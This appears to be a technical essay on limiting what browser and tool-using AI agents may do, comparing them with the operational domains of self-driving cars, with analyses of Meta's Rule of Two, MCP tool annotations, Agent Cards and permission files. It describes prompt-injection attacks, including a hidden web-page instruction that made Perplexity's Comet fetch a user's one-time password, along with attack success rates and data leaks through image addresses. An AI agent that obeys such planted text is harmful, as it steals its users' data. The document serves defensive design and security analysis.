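OpenAI launched its ChatGPT Atlas browser in October 2025. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes its ChatGPT sidebar and optional Agent Mode, which can shop or plan a trip across the user's open tabs. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted two months after the launch that prompt injection may never have a complete solution.

Gray Swan's tests from that period allow a rough comparison of the underlying models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers with 100 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5 63% of the time. Rates for other models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, were as high as 92%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced their models, and the tests covered only the models, not any protection the browser adds.

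Vardanyan describes an injection attack on Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity. The security team at Brave, a rival browser company, hid instructions in a web page. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet fetched a one-time password from the user's email. Browsers normally stop one site from reading another site's data, but an agent that is logged in to both can read from one and type into the other, much as its user could.

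### An average and a worst case

The case for an ODD usually rests on a rate, such as Waymo's count of injuries per million miles over whatever weather and traffic its cars happened to encounter. Relying on such a rate means assuming that conditions arise without regard to the car's weaknesses. Rain, for example, is no more likely when a car's tyres are worn. This nonadversarial assumption fails for browser agents, and Kang and colleagues noted that it fails for their cyber-defence agents too.

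Let *f*(*x*) be the chance that page *x* misleads the agent, and let *q*(*x*) be the share of the agent's reading that consists of page *x*. If pages turn up regardless of the agent's weaknesses, the risk per page is an average:

*r* = Σ *q*(*x*) *f*(*x*)

An attacker chooses *x*. If *P* is the set of pages the attacker can get the agent to read, the risk is

*r*ₐ = max *f*(*x*), for *x* in *P*

Suppose one page in 10,000 always misleads the agent and the others never do. An agent that reads 100 pages drawn at random has a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰ chance of failing, or about 1%. Now suppose somebody who knows which page it is emails the link to a user whose agent handles the inbox. If the agent opens nine out of ten such links, it fails about 90% of the time, even though the page is as rare as before.

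An attacker can target the agent through a product review or shared calendar entry that it will read, without controlling the whole site. Dishonest sellers in the simulated restaurant market likewise only needed to edit their own descriptions.

### What 30,000 safe pages would prove

Suppose a deployer runs its agent on 30,000 pages drawn at random from those the agent normally reads, and nothing goes wrong. By the rule of thumb used above for Utah's prescriptions, the true failure rate on such pages is probably below 3/30,000, or one in 10,000. That assurance may be enough for a user whom nobody is targeting.

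But if the true rate is just under that limit, an attacker who tries 30,000 pages of the same kind has about a 95% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it on every copy of the agent. A real attacker would need far fewer tries, because attackers don't pick pages at random. They can also test pages privately with an ordinary subscription, so the deployer may see nothing until the attack has succeeded.

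Car testers divide a large domain into combinations of conditions, such as heavy rain on a wet road, and assume that the car behaves much the same throughout each one. A deployer could sort web pages by language, length and type of site, but two pages in the same group can differ by a single sentence that contains an attack. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible strings of 20 words. Most are gibberish, but that doesn't rule them out as attacks.

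Unlike fog, attackers change their wording to get past a probe, so the success rate depends on who writes the attacks. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5 with safeguards, 1.4% of attacks succeeded in November 2025, but 16.7% succeeded when professional red-teamers supplied new ones. Anthropic also changed the model's reasoning settings and the grading method between the tests, so the new attacks may not account for the whole difference. The safeguards cut the success rate by more than four-fifths against the older attacks, but by only about a twentieth against the newer ones.

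Tests with repeated attempts come closer to what a determined attacker would do. In Gray Swan's test of Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those last two figures would have been 38% and more than 99%. So some test scenarios seem to resist almost every attack while others fail after a few tries, and an attacker who can choose the scenario would choose one that fails easily.

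The zero for Opus 5 should be read with the same caution. No successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%, and that limit applies only to attacks like those tested. For the older Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported a rate below 0.08% in an internal test that combined known techniques, with its safeguards on. Gray Swan found a rate of 5.5% for the same model with 15 attempts in a different setting, about 70 times as high. Both figures may be right for their own tests, but neither could be used as the failure rate in an operating domain.

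Still, the improvement since 2025 is large, and it matters to users because most criminals can't carry out an attack that needs a skilled team. Willison's 11.2% figure no longer describes the product. But attackers can send many emails, and at a 0.3% success rate, an attacker who reached 10,000 agents would succeed with about 30 of them.

### Altered road signs

Cars also face hostile conditions. A few stickers on a stop sign can make an image classifier classify it as a speed limit sign. The car industry has separate standards for attacks and for the limits of a car's performance.

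ISO 21448 (2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken but the design can't handle a situation, such as low sun blinding a camera. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity. Engineers using it rate a threat by how much damage it could do and how feasible the attack is, which they can judge by the time, expertise and equipment the attacker would need. The rating doesn't depend on how often the situation would arise by chance, so the security standard doesn't rely on the nonadversarial assumption.

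An altered sign fits neither standard perfectly, because the hazard is deliberate but nobody has broken into the car's electronics. The separation still works in practice because such attacks are rare and local. The attacker has to go to the junction, commits an offence by tampering with the sign, and affects only the cars that pass. The car may also have a map that shows a stop sign there. Engineers can therefore measure ordinary driving first and consider attacks afterwards without distorting either result much.

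Some of a browser agent's failures are just as easy to classify. When Vardanyan tried Atlas in October 2025, it often picked the wrong day in online calendars whose cells were only 24 pixels wide. This is a performance limit, and testing Atlas on a random sample of calendars would measure it well.

Prompt injection is harder to separate from normal operation because the agent's job includes reading text written by strangers. An attacker can publish a page or send an email without tampering with anything, which costs almost nothing and can be done from anywhere. In ISO/SAE 21434 terms, this makes the attack very feasible, at least once someone has found wording that works.

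A browser agent also can't ignore every instruction on a page. A form may require it to enter the date with the day first, tick a box or attach a copy of a passport. The passport request is normal on a government's visa site, but a fake site uses the same request for theft. FIDES avoids having to tell the two apart by checking only integrity labels, so it also blocks genuine bills.

The same weakness can also cause harm without an attacker. Suppose a help page tells readers to delete their old settings before installing an update. The author meant this for people with a different version, but an agent that was only supposed to summarise the page might delete the settings. That case belongs under ISO 21448, but it would belong under ISO/SAE 21434 if somebody had planted the sentence, even though the agent would do the same thing.

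A deployer can still analyze ordinary errors and hostile content separately. A random sample of pages that people wrote for other people can be used to estimate how often the agent goes wrong on such pages. To determine what the agent could do if a stranger wrote its instructions, the deployer can review its logins and tools without estimating any probability.

### Lists of permitted sites

Willison (2025) also quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier, who considered any AI that may encounter untrusted input in an adversarial environment vulnerable to prompt injection. If he is right, a browser agent's limits are dependable only if they hold regardless of what the page contains.

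An allowlist of sites is the simplest way to limit where a browser agent operates, and the closest equivalent to Waymo's map. Anthropic lets a company's administrators restrict Claude in Chrome to approved domains. Before the agent opens an address, a program compares it with the list, and no text on a page can change the result.

By contrast, the categories that Anthropic blocked in the pilot form a permissive definition, which admits any site not excluded. Somebody then has to classify every site on the web, including new ones. Blocking banks also does more to limit what an attacker can gain than to keep hostile text out, and it would not have stopped the email about mailbox hygiene.

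That email also shows the main weakness of an allowlist, which controls which sites the agent visits but not who writes on them. Almost any user would approve their inbox, but anyone can put text in it. Shops with reviews and public code repositories where strangers report bugs have the same problem, and an attacker needs only one such site on the list.

An allowlist makes it harder to get stolen data out, since the agent can't open the attacker's site. But the agent can still send a message anywhere from an approved webmail site. A web address can also contain data, so a page that makes the browser load an outside image may leak information even if the agent never leaves the approved site. The program therefore has to check every request the browser sends, including those for images.

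A deployer could improve on a single list of permitted sites by having one list for reading and a shorter one for typing and clicking. An agent that compares hotels might read twenty travel sites but fill in forms only on the company's booking system. Fake reviews could still steer it to a bad hotel, but they couldn't make it post the traveller's details on any other site.

Vardanyan goes further, concluding from his company's experience running a browser agent that developers should build specialised agents, with safety limits enforced in code, instead of one agent that can browse anything. He considers even a 1% rate of successful attacks unacceptable for an agent with access to email, banking and company systems. He has a product of this kind to sell, but his argument doesn't depend on that, because a narrow agent has fewer permissions for an attacker to misuse, whatever its failure rate.

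### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts a combination of powers. Until research finds a way to detect and refuse injections reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrusted input
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside

A typical theft works only if hostile text reaches the agent, the agent has access to something valuable, and the agent sends it out. If a task needs all three properties, Meta wants a person, or "another reliable means of validation", to approve what the agent does.

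Meta's main example is an assistant that manages an inbox. Without A, it reads only emails from trusted senders, such as close friends. Without B, it works in a test environment with no real data. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft before it goes out.

The rule is a statement about the agent's operating domain. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be 1 if the agent has the corresponding property and 0 if it hasn't. The domain for unsupervised work is then

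{(*a*, *b*, *c*) : *a* + *b* + *c* ≤ 2}

which contains seven of the eight combinations. As with the test server and the production server, separate lists couldn't express this limit. The rule also combines surroundings with system configuration, since A depends on who can write what the agent reads, and C depends on its tools.

Like an allowlist, the rule is easy to check before a session begins. A program can go through the agent's tools and permissions and count how many of the rule's three conditions they meet. It doesn't have to decide whether a page is hostile, a judgement that attackers know how to manipulate.

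A browser agent in the user's normal browser breaks Meta's rule from the start, because it reads pages by strangers, has the user's logins, and can click "send". The rule therefore requires approval for its actions. Anthropic's pilot asked the user before high-risk actions, while the current version can leave this check to the classifier. Whether a classifier counts as a reliable means of validation depends on how far one trusts test results like the 0% and 0.3% above. A person clicking "approve" all day may not do better, and Meta gives the example of a user who blindly confirms a warning.

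### Where two properties are still too many

Some security writers liked the rule because it doesn't depend on the model's good judgement. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blog post, welcomed the growing popularity of "hard boundaries" and complained that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still claimed prompt injection could be fixed.

But an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. The diagram that accompanied the rule labels every overlap of two properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). In its text, Meta claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences. An agent with A and C but no private data could still post spam under the company's name. An agent with A and B could give its user false information, and the user might act on it. Meta lists spam and misinformation among the problems the rule doesn't solve, so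 "less dangerous" would have been a better label.

The rule also depends on how people classify each property, even if a program does the counting. An email from a close friend's account may not be trusted input if a thief has the friend's password. The coding agent in Meta's example filters its data by author, but a trusted colleague may paste in a stranger's text, as with the bug report in a private GitHub repository. Property B is no easier to classify, since one department may consider a company's list of suppliers harmless while another considers it secret.

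Meta allows an exception that makes the boundary less clear. An agent may start with A and C, browse the internet, permanently lose the ability to communicate (C), and then gain access to internal systems (B). It has then had all three properties in one session, which the rule as stated forbids. Meta reasons that an attack must go from A to B to C, so it fails if C is gone before B begins.

That protects against theft, because the agent can't send out what it reads. But C also includes changing things, and Meta's example turns off only communication. If the agent can still edit internal records, a page it read earlier could make it delete them. A deployer that uses this exception should also make the agent's internal access read-only, or start a new session to clear the page from its context.

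Meta acknowledges that people will want agents that don't fit the rule, such as ones that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. It intends to research whether a second agent could approve them instead. If that agent reads the same hostile page, the attacker could mislead it too. Showing it only the user's request and the proposed action would be safer. It could then recognise that the user didn't ask for emails to be forwarded, though it would find it harder to spot a normal-looking booking for the wrong hotel.

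## Agent Cards, tool annotations and permission files: what is already written down

A program can check whether an agent follows Meta's Rule of Two only if somebody has recorded what each of the agent's tools can do. Three kinds of document already contain some of that information. An Agent Card describes a whole agent to other agents, tool annotations describe single tools, and permission files limit what an agent may do on a particular machine. Together they cover several of the dimensions of an agent operating domain, though nobody designed them for that purpose.

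### Agent Cards

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies give each other tasks. Before a customer's agent contacts a supplier's agent, it downloads the supplier's Agent Card from a standard address on the supplier's website. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines the fields in version 1. Every card must list the agent's skills and the types of file or text it accepts and returns, such as PDF. It can also state how callers must authenticate, for example with a key or a login token, and can set different requirements for each skill.

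The skills are the closest thing on the card to a task class. Each has a name, a description and keywords, and may have sample requests, all in ordinary language. The definition calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept", meaning a set of behaviours at which the agent is likely to succeed. Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), points out that skills have no defined semantics, so matching a task to an agent still requires a language model or a hand-written table. Two suppliers could both list "invoice processing" even if one agent only reads invoices and the other also pays them.

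The Agent Card has no field for the agent's tools. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is designed to let agents work together without access to each other's internals. This protects trade secrets, but a caller can't learn from the card whether the other agent can move money or delete records.

Version 1 specifies how a supplier can sign its card. Both signing and verifying are optional, according to AG2's *Card Signing*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents. Without a signature check, someone who tampers with a card can redirect tasks to another server, drop a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks. Ghumare warns that the card's descriptions can also carry a prompt injection, because the caller's program puts those descriptions in the model's context.

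A valid signature proves only that the card hasn't changed since the holder of a certain key signed it. The caller still has to decide whether to trust that holder, and even a trustworthy company may overstate what its agent can do.

### Abilities and limits

Suppose a card lists a single skill, matching invoices to purchase orders. The supplier is advertising an ability. It hasn't promised that the agent will refuse to change a customer's bank details, which would be a limit. If *S* is the set of tasks in the document, the two statements are:

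- Ability: if a task is in *S*, the agent will probably do it well.
- Limit: if a task is not in *S*, the agent will not do it.

An agent's abilities and its limits don't follow from each other, and they need different tests. A tester measures an ability as a success rate over a sample of tasks, while a single violation shows that a limit doesn't hold. A car's ODD combines the two, because the manufacturer designs the car to work inside the domain and to stop or hand over control when it leaves. An Agent Card covers only abilities, and a permission file covers only limits, since permission to write to a folder doesn't affect how well a coding agent writes code.

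An A2A agent can still reject a task, or pause it until the caller supplies a credential or an approval. According to Ghumare, the pause does not itself authorise anything, and the agent must not assume that a credential received during the pause also covers later messages. These are sensible rules for a domain exit, but the caller discovers the limit only after sending the task, which may include a confidential document such as an invoice.

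### Four hints about a tool

Tool annotations are part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools. They are four yes-or-no hints that a server, the program that provides a tool, can attach to it. The client, the program that connects the agent to the server, can use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. The Model Context Protocol blog (2026) explained the hints in March. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, so even a small field in the protocol can affect many agents.

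| Hint | What "true" means | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False |
| `destructiveHint` | A change may destroy something, and not only add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with the world outside its own system | True |

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the project's developers first discussed annotations, the protocol's co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust.

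The cautious defaults partly address his concern. Each of the four hints defaults to the worst case, so a server's hints can only make a client that applies the defaults less careful. Such a client can therefore ignore an unknown server's hints without losing any safety, though it loses some convenience. In practice many servers leave the hints out, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

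An accurate hint can still mislead. A supplier could truthfully mark a payment tool as non-destructive, because a payment adds a row to a ledger and deletes nothing. A client that warned users only about destructive tools would then send the money without a warning. Hsu and colleagues' action classes handle this better because they distinguish actions by whether somebody can undo them.

The hints also describe each tool separately, although the March post treats risk as a property of the session. A tool that searches emails is much more dangerous if the agent can also send them. Meta's rule requires a client to identify which of the three properties each tool has, but `openWorldHint` doesn't separate reading from sending, and no hint marks private data. The post recommends network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't leak data.

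A tool's input schema, which specifies the arguments the tool accepts, is a firmer limit. A supplier can use it to cap a payment at €500, and the specification requires servers to validate their inputs. However, the supplier controls this limit, and it applies to every agent given the same schema.

The July version of the protocol added no annotations. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of protocol-level sessions, so the protocol has no place to set a limit on session length. It also deprecates Roots, a feature that let a client specify which directories a server should work in. Developers should now pass directories as tool arguments or put them in the server's configuration. One of the few boundaries the protocol standardized will therefore move into each server's own settings.

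### Permission settings of coding agents

Coding agents can run commands on their users' machines, so their makers have had to let people restrict them. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products as of April, most of them for coding. In 16 of them, somebody can configure what the agent may touch. The settings apply to six kinds of object:

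- Tools and commands, which GitHub's Copilot CLI allows or denies with flags
- Files and directories, which the code editor Windsurf can hide from its agent with an ignore file
- Networks, which OpenAI's Codex switches off by default
- Execution environments, such as the isolated cloud machine in which the agent Manus works
- Code repositories and cloud resources, such as the repositories a user opens to the coding agent Devin
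- Programming interfaces and credentials, which Google's agent toolkit restricts through the scope of a login token

The first and last items are mostly system configuration, while the others describe the agent's surroundings. Product makers put both kinds in the same settings, as with the bank's tools in the Agent Reliability Profile.

Wang and colleagues compare the settings along six design dimensions. Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, differ on nearly all of them.

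| Design dimension | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Execution environment and network | Commands, directories and network hosts |
| How the user defines the boundary | By choosing a mode | In a settings file and by choosing a mode |
| Granularity | One switch for everything | Separate entries for tools, directories and hosts |
| Enforcement | The operating system | A blocklist in the program, plus the operating system |
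| Default | Closed | Common actions allowed, risky ones need approval |
| Change during a session | Fixed once chosen | Usually only widens |

The granularity of a setting determines which limits a deployer can express. The finest settings in the study apply to the values inside a single call, so they can treat a payment of €50 differently from one of €50,000, which a switch for the whole agent can't do. Google's Gemini CLI has rules of this kind.

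How a limit is enforced matters at least as much. Several products also read plain-language instructions from a file, such as Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md`. A user can write "never touch the payroll folder" there, but that limit works only if the model follows it, as with the airline's worded policy. If the user blocks the folder in the sandbox settings instead, the operating system denies access even if the model tries to open it.

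The last row of the table describes a problem that vehicles don't have. When a user clicks "always allow", the product stores the permission, and the agent's domain grows. Users rarely shrink it, and hardly any product shows them how far it has grown. In their main text, Wang and colleagues name only two systems that support narrowing the domain, although their appendix adds that people can edit Claude Code's settings. The original file may no longer describe what the agent can do a month after somebody approved it.

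According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reports 84% fewer approval prompts when Claude Code automatically allows actions that stay inside its sandbox. This shifts the work from judging individual commands to setting the sandbox's boundary correctly once.

The study relies on public documentation, and some of its findings are already out of date. It found no product that let users label data, but in May Microsoft added this ability to its Agent Framework as an experimental feature called FIDES. It also found no product that compared an agent's actions with the user's request, but Claude in Chrome's classifier now does this.

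### Coverage by dimension

The table compares the three kinds of document with the dimensions from the earlier cases.

| | Agent Card | Tool annotations | Permission file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task class | Skills, described in words | Nothing | At most an instruction in words |
| Tools | Nothing | Four hints for each tool | Lists of allowed and denied tools, sometimes with limits on arguments |
| Data sensitivity | Nothing; file types only | Nothing yet | Folders, as a rough substitute |
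| Target system | Nothing | Only whether the tool reaches outside | Directories, repositories, hosts, sandboxes |
| Counterparty | How callers must log in | Only whether the tool reaches outside | Network hosts, but not people or firms |
| Session length | Nothing | Nothing | Not among the six objects |
| Tool health | Nothing | Only whether a repeat is safe | Not among the six objects |
| Who vouches for it | The agent's provider, with an optional signature | The tool's supplier | The user or administrator, with software enforcing many entries |

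These documents almost never cover session length or tool health, although a counter or an error log is enough to measure them. Task class appears mainly as prose, which software can't check. Difficulty of measurement therefore doesn't explain the gaps. The formats probably reflect what people needed at the time to find agents, decide when to show a confirmation box and keep a coding agent away from the wrong files.

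The last row matters when the documents disagree. If a supplier marks a tool as read-only and the deployer's permission file denies it, the deployer's entry should take precedence, because the deployer bears the loss and its software can enforce the entry. The supplier's claim is still useful to whoever writes the permission file. A server's stated identity also needs checking, because the Model Context Protocol's reference for Python developers describes it as "self-reported and unverified" and unsuitable for security decisions.

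### A declaration for an invoice agent

Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. The declaration below uses the inclusions, exclusions and conditions of ISO 34503, and its figures are arbitrary. The comment after each line gives the existing format that has a field for it, if any, and then whether software could check the line during operation.

```yaml
agent: invoice-handler
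mode: restrictive
include:
  task: pay invoices for goods received       # Agent Card | no
  input: PDF                                  # Agent Card | yes
  tools: [read_file, read_order,
          find_supplier, schedule_payment,
          cancel_payment, ask_clerk]          # permission file | yes
  target: live ledger, agent's own login      # permission file | yes
  counterparty: suppliers in the register     # none | yes
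  data: labelled internal or supplier         # none | yes
  session: one invoice, up to 60 tool calls   # none | yes
exclude:
  folders: [payroll, tax]                     # permission file | yes
  invoices: in dispute                        # none | no
conditions:
  - if amount > 500 EUR:
      clerk approves                          # permission file | yes
  - if amount > order total:
      clerk approves                          # none | yes
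  - if bank account differs from register:
      refuse payment                          # none | yes
  - if over 5% of ledger calls failed
    in the last 10 minutes:
      start no new payments                   # none | yes
  - if the invoice looks unusual:
      clerk approves                          # none | no
exit: cancel unsent payment, tell clerk       # none | yes
```

Software could check 12 of the 15 commented lines, but only six have a field in an existing format. Tool annotations hold none of the lines, because each line records a decision by the wholesaler and the annotations contain only what a supplier says about its tool. The annotations would still help the wholesaler sort the six tools into those that read and those that write.

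The exclusions make exceptions to what is permitted, as in the Agent Reliability Profile. For example, `read_file` could open a payroll file, and an invoice for goods received may also be in dispute.

The line about bank accounts protects against a common fraud in which somebody sends a genuine-looking invoice with a new account number. The agent doesn't have to recognise the fraud, because the payment program compares the account with the supplier register, which none of the agent's tools can change. A clerk should confirm any new account by phoning a number the wholesaler already has.

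Permissions alone are not enough to check the exit line. A program can confirm afterwards that the ledger contains no pending payment and that the invoice is in the clerk's queue. If the payment call timed out, the program first has to find out whether the bank received the order. A payment can be cancelled only until the bank sends the money, so `schedule_payment` should delay sending by a few hours.

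The wholesaler could publish the whole declaration on an Agent Card today, because the card format allows extensions that can contain any structured data. A provider can mark an extension as required, but this obliges the caller to comply with it and doesn't bind the agent to its own limits. MCP tool definitions have a similar space for private fields. In either place, other companies' software would ignore the declaration or be unable to interpret it until somebody standardised the names and units.

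### From YAML to logic

Carmakers have a similar task, because their ODDs are often written in YAML and somebody has to compare them with the conditions on the road. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) describes a tool that translates a written ODD into logical formulas for a solver, a program that determines whether any set of values can make all the formulas true.

Their example is a parking assistant. It may operate in a parking lot longer than 12 metres on a curve, but not where there is a puddle or snow and the car would stand on the shoulder or partly in its lane. As a formula, the domain is

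*D* = (length > 12 ∧ curve) ∧ ¬((puddle ∨ snow) ∧ (shoulder ∨ lane))

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Suppose the car finds a 13-metre lot on a curve, covered in snow, on the shoulder. The first bracket is true, but so is the excluded combination, so *D* is false. The solver reports that *D* and the current conditions can't hold together, which means the car is outside its domain.

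VeriODD can also test *D* without any current conditions. If no values satisfy it, the rules contradict each other and the car could never operate. Rafie and colleagues wrote 145 tests of the translation and ran the tool on up to 5,000 situations, using one small domain and one with 1,000 variables. The running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. This is good evidence that software can handle the logic of a long declaration, but not that a car's sensors would supply the right values.

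Part of the invoice declaration translates just as easily:

*D* = registered ∧ account matches ∧ (amount ≤ 500 ∨ clerk approved)

Suppose an invoice for €480 comes from a registered supplier, but the bank account lookup has failed. The solver has no value for "account matches", so it can treat that condition as true. It then reports that the known facts are compatible with *D*, and a payment program that treated this result as permission would send money to an unchecked account.

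The program should ask the opposite question. Let *K* be the known facts. The payment is certainly inside the domain only if

*K* ∧ ¬*D*

has no solution, meaning that no possible value of the missing facts could put it outside. Here there is a solution, in which the account doesn't match, so the payment has to wait. This test makes missing information count as "outside", the rule that would have stopped SecODD's agent from isolating a server during a migration. When every value is known, both questions lead to the same decision.

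For a single payment with complete information, a few lines of ordinary code would do as well as a solver. A solver is more useful when somebody changes the declaration. If

*D*(new) ∧ ¬*D*(old)

has a solution, the new version permits something the old one didn't, and the solver can produce an example. A coding agent's program could run this test whenever a user clicks "always allow" and show the example before storing the permission. A buyer could compare a target operational domain with a vendor's declared domain in the same way. VeriODD doesn't offer these comparisons, but they need only the formulas it already produces.

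Each value needs a source that the agent shouldn't be able to edit. The payment call contains the amount, finance staff maintain the register, and the program that runs the agent counts the calls. Nothing in the declaration supplies a value for "in dispute", and the dispute may be in an email, a phone call or a colleague's memory. If the wholesaler had staff tick a box in the ledger when they dispute an invoice, that line would be as easy to check as the amount. A tick box wouldn't help with "looks unusual", so the wholesaler has to either replace it with conditions that software can measure, such as an amount more than twice the supplier's average, or accept a language model's judgement.

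### Standards work in 2026

The most relevant work is on tool annotations. By March, developers had submitted five proposals for new annotations or related features. One, from GitHub and OpenAI, would add trust and sensitivity annotations, which would begin to fill the table's gap on data sensitivity. Another would mark tools whose output is unsafe. An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Cloudflare and Anthropic is reviewing this work, but it can only make recommendations.

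Open questions about the Model Context Protocol include whether annotations should be able to change between calls, and whether a tool's results should have annotations too. Both changes would help, because one email search may return a newsletter and the next a contract, and a fixed label on the search tool is bound to be wrong for one of them. An annotation that can change could also show that a tool is working badly.

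Any changes will take time. According to its blog, the Model Context Protocol project moved in November to two releases a year and plans the next for 30 March 2027. On the regular schedule, proposals for that release would have to be final by mid-January.

Recent work on Agent Cards concerns signatures and disclosure. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft from February that expires on 1 September, describes it as a problem that a card reveals all of an agent's capabilities to anyone who looks it up. It proposes cards that disclose only selected parts and that a caller can verify cryptographically. This would suit a company that doesn't want competitors to study its agents. But if the cards also included limits, a provider could hide those too, so a standard would have to require their disclosure.
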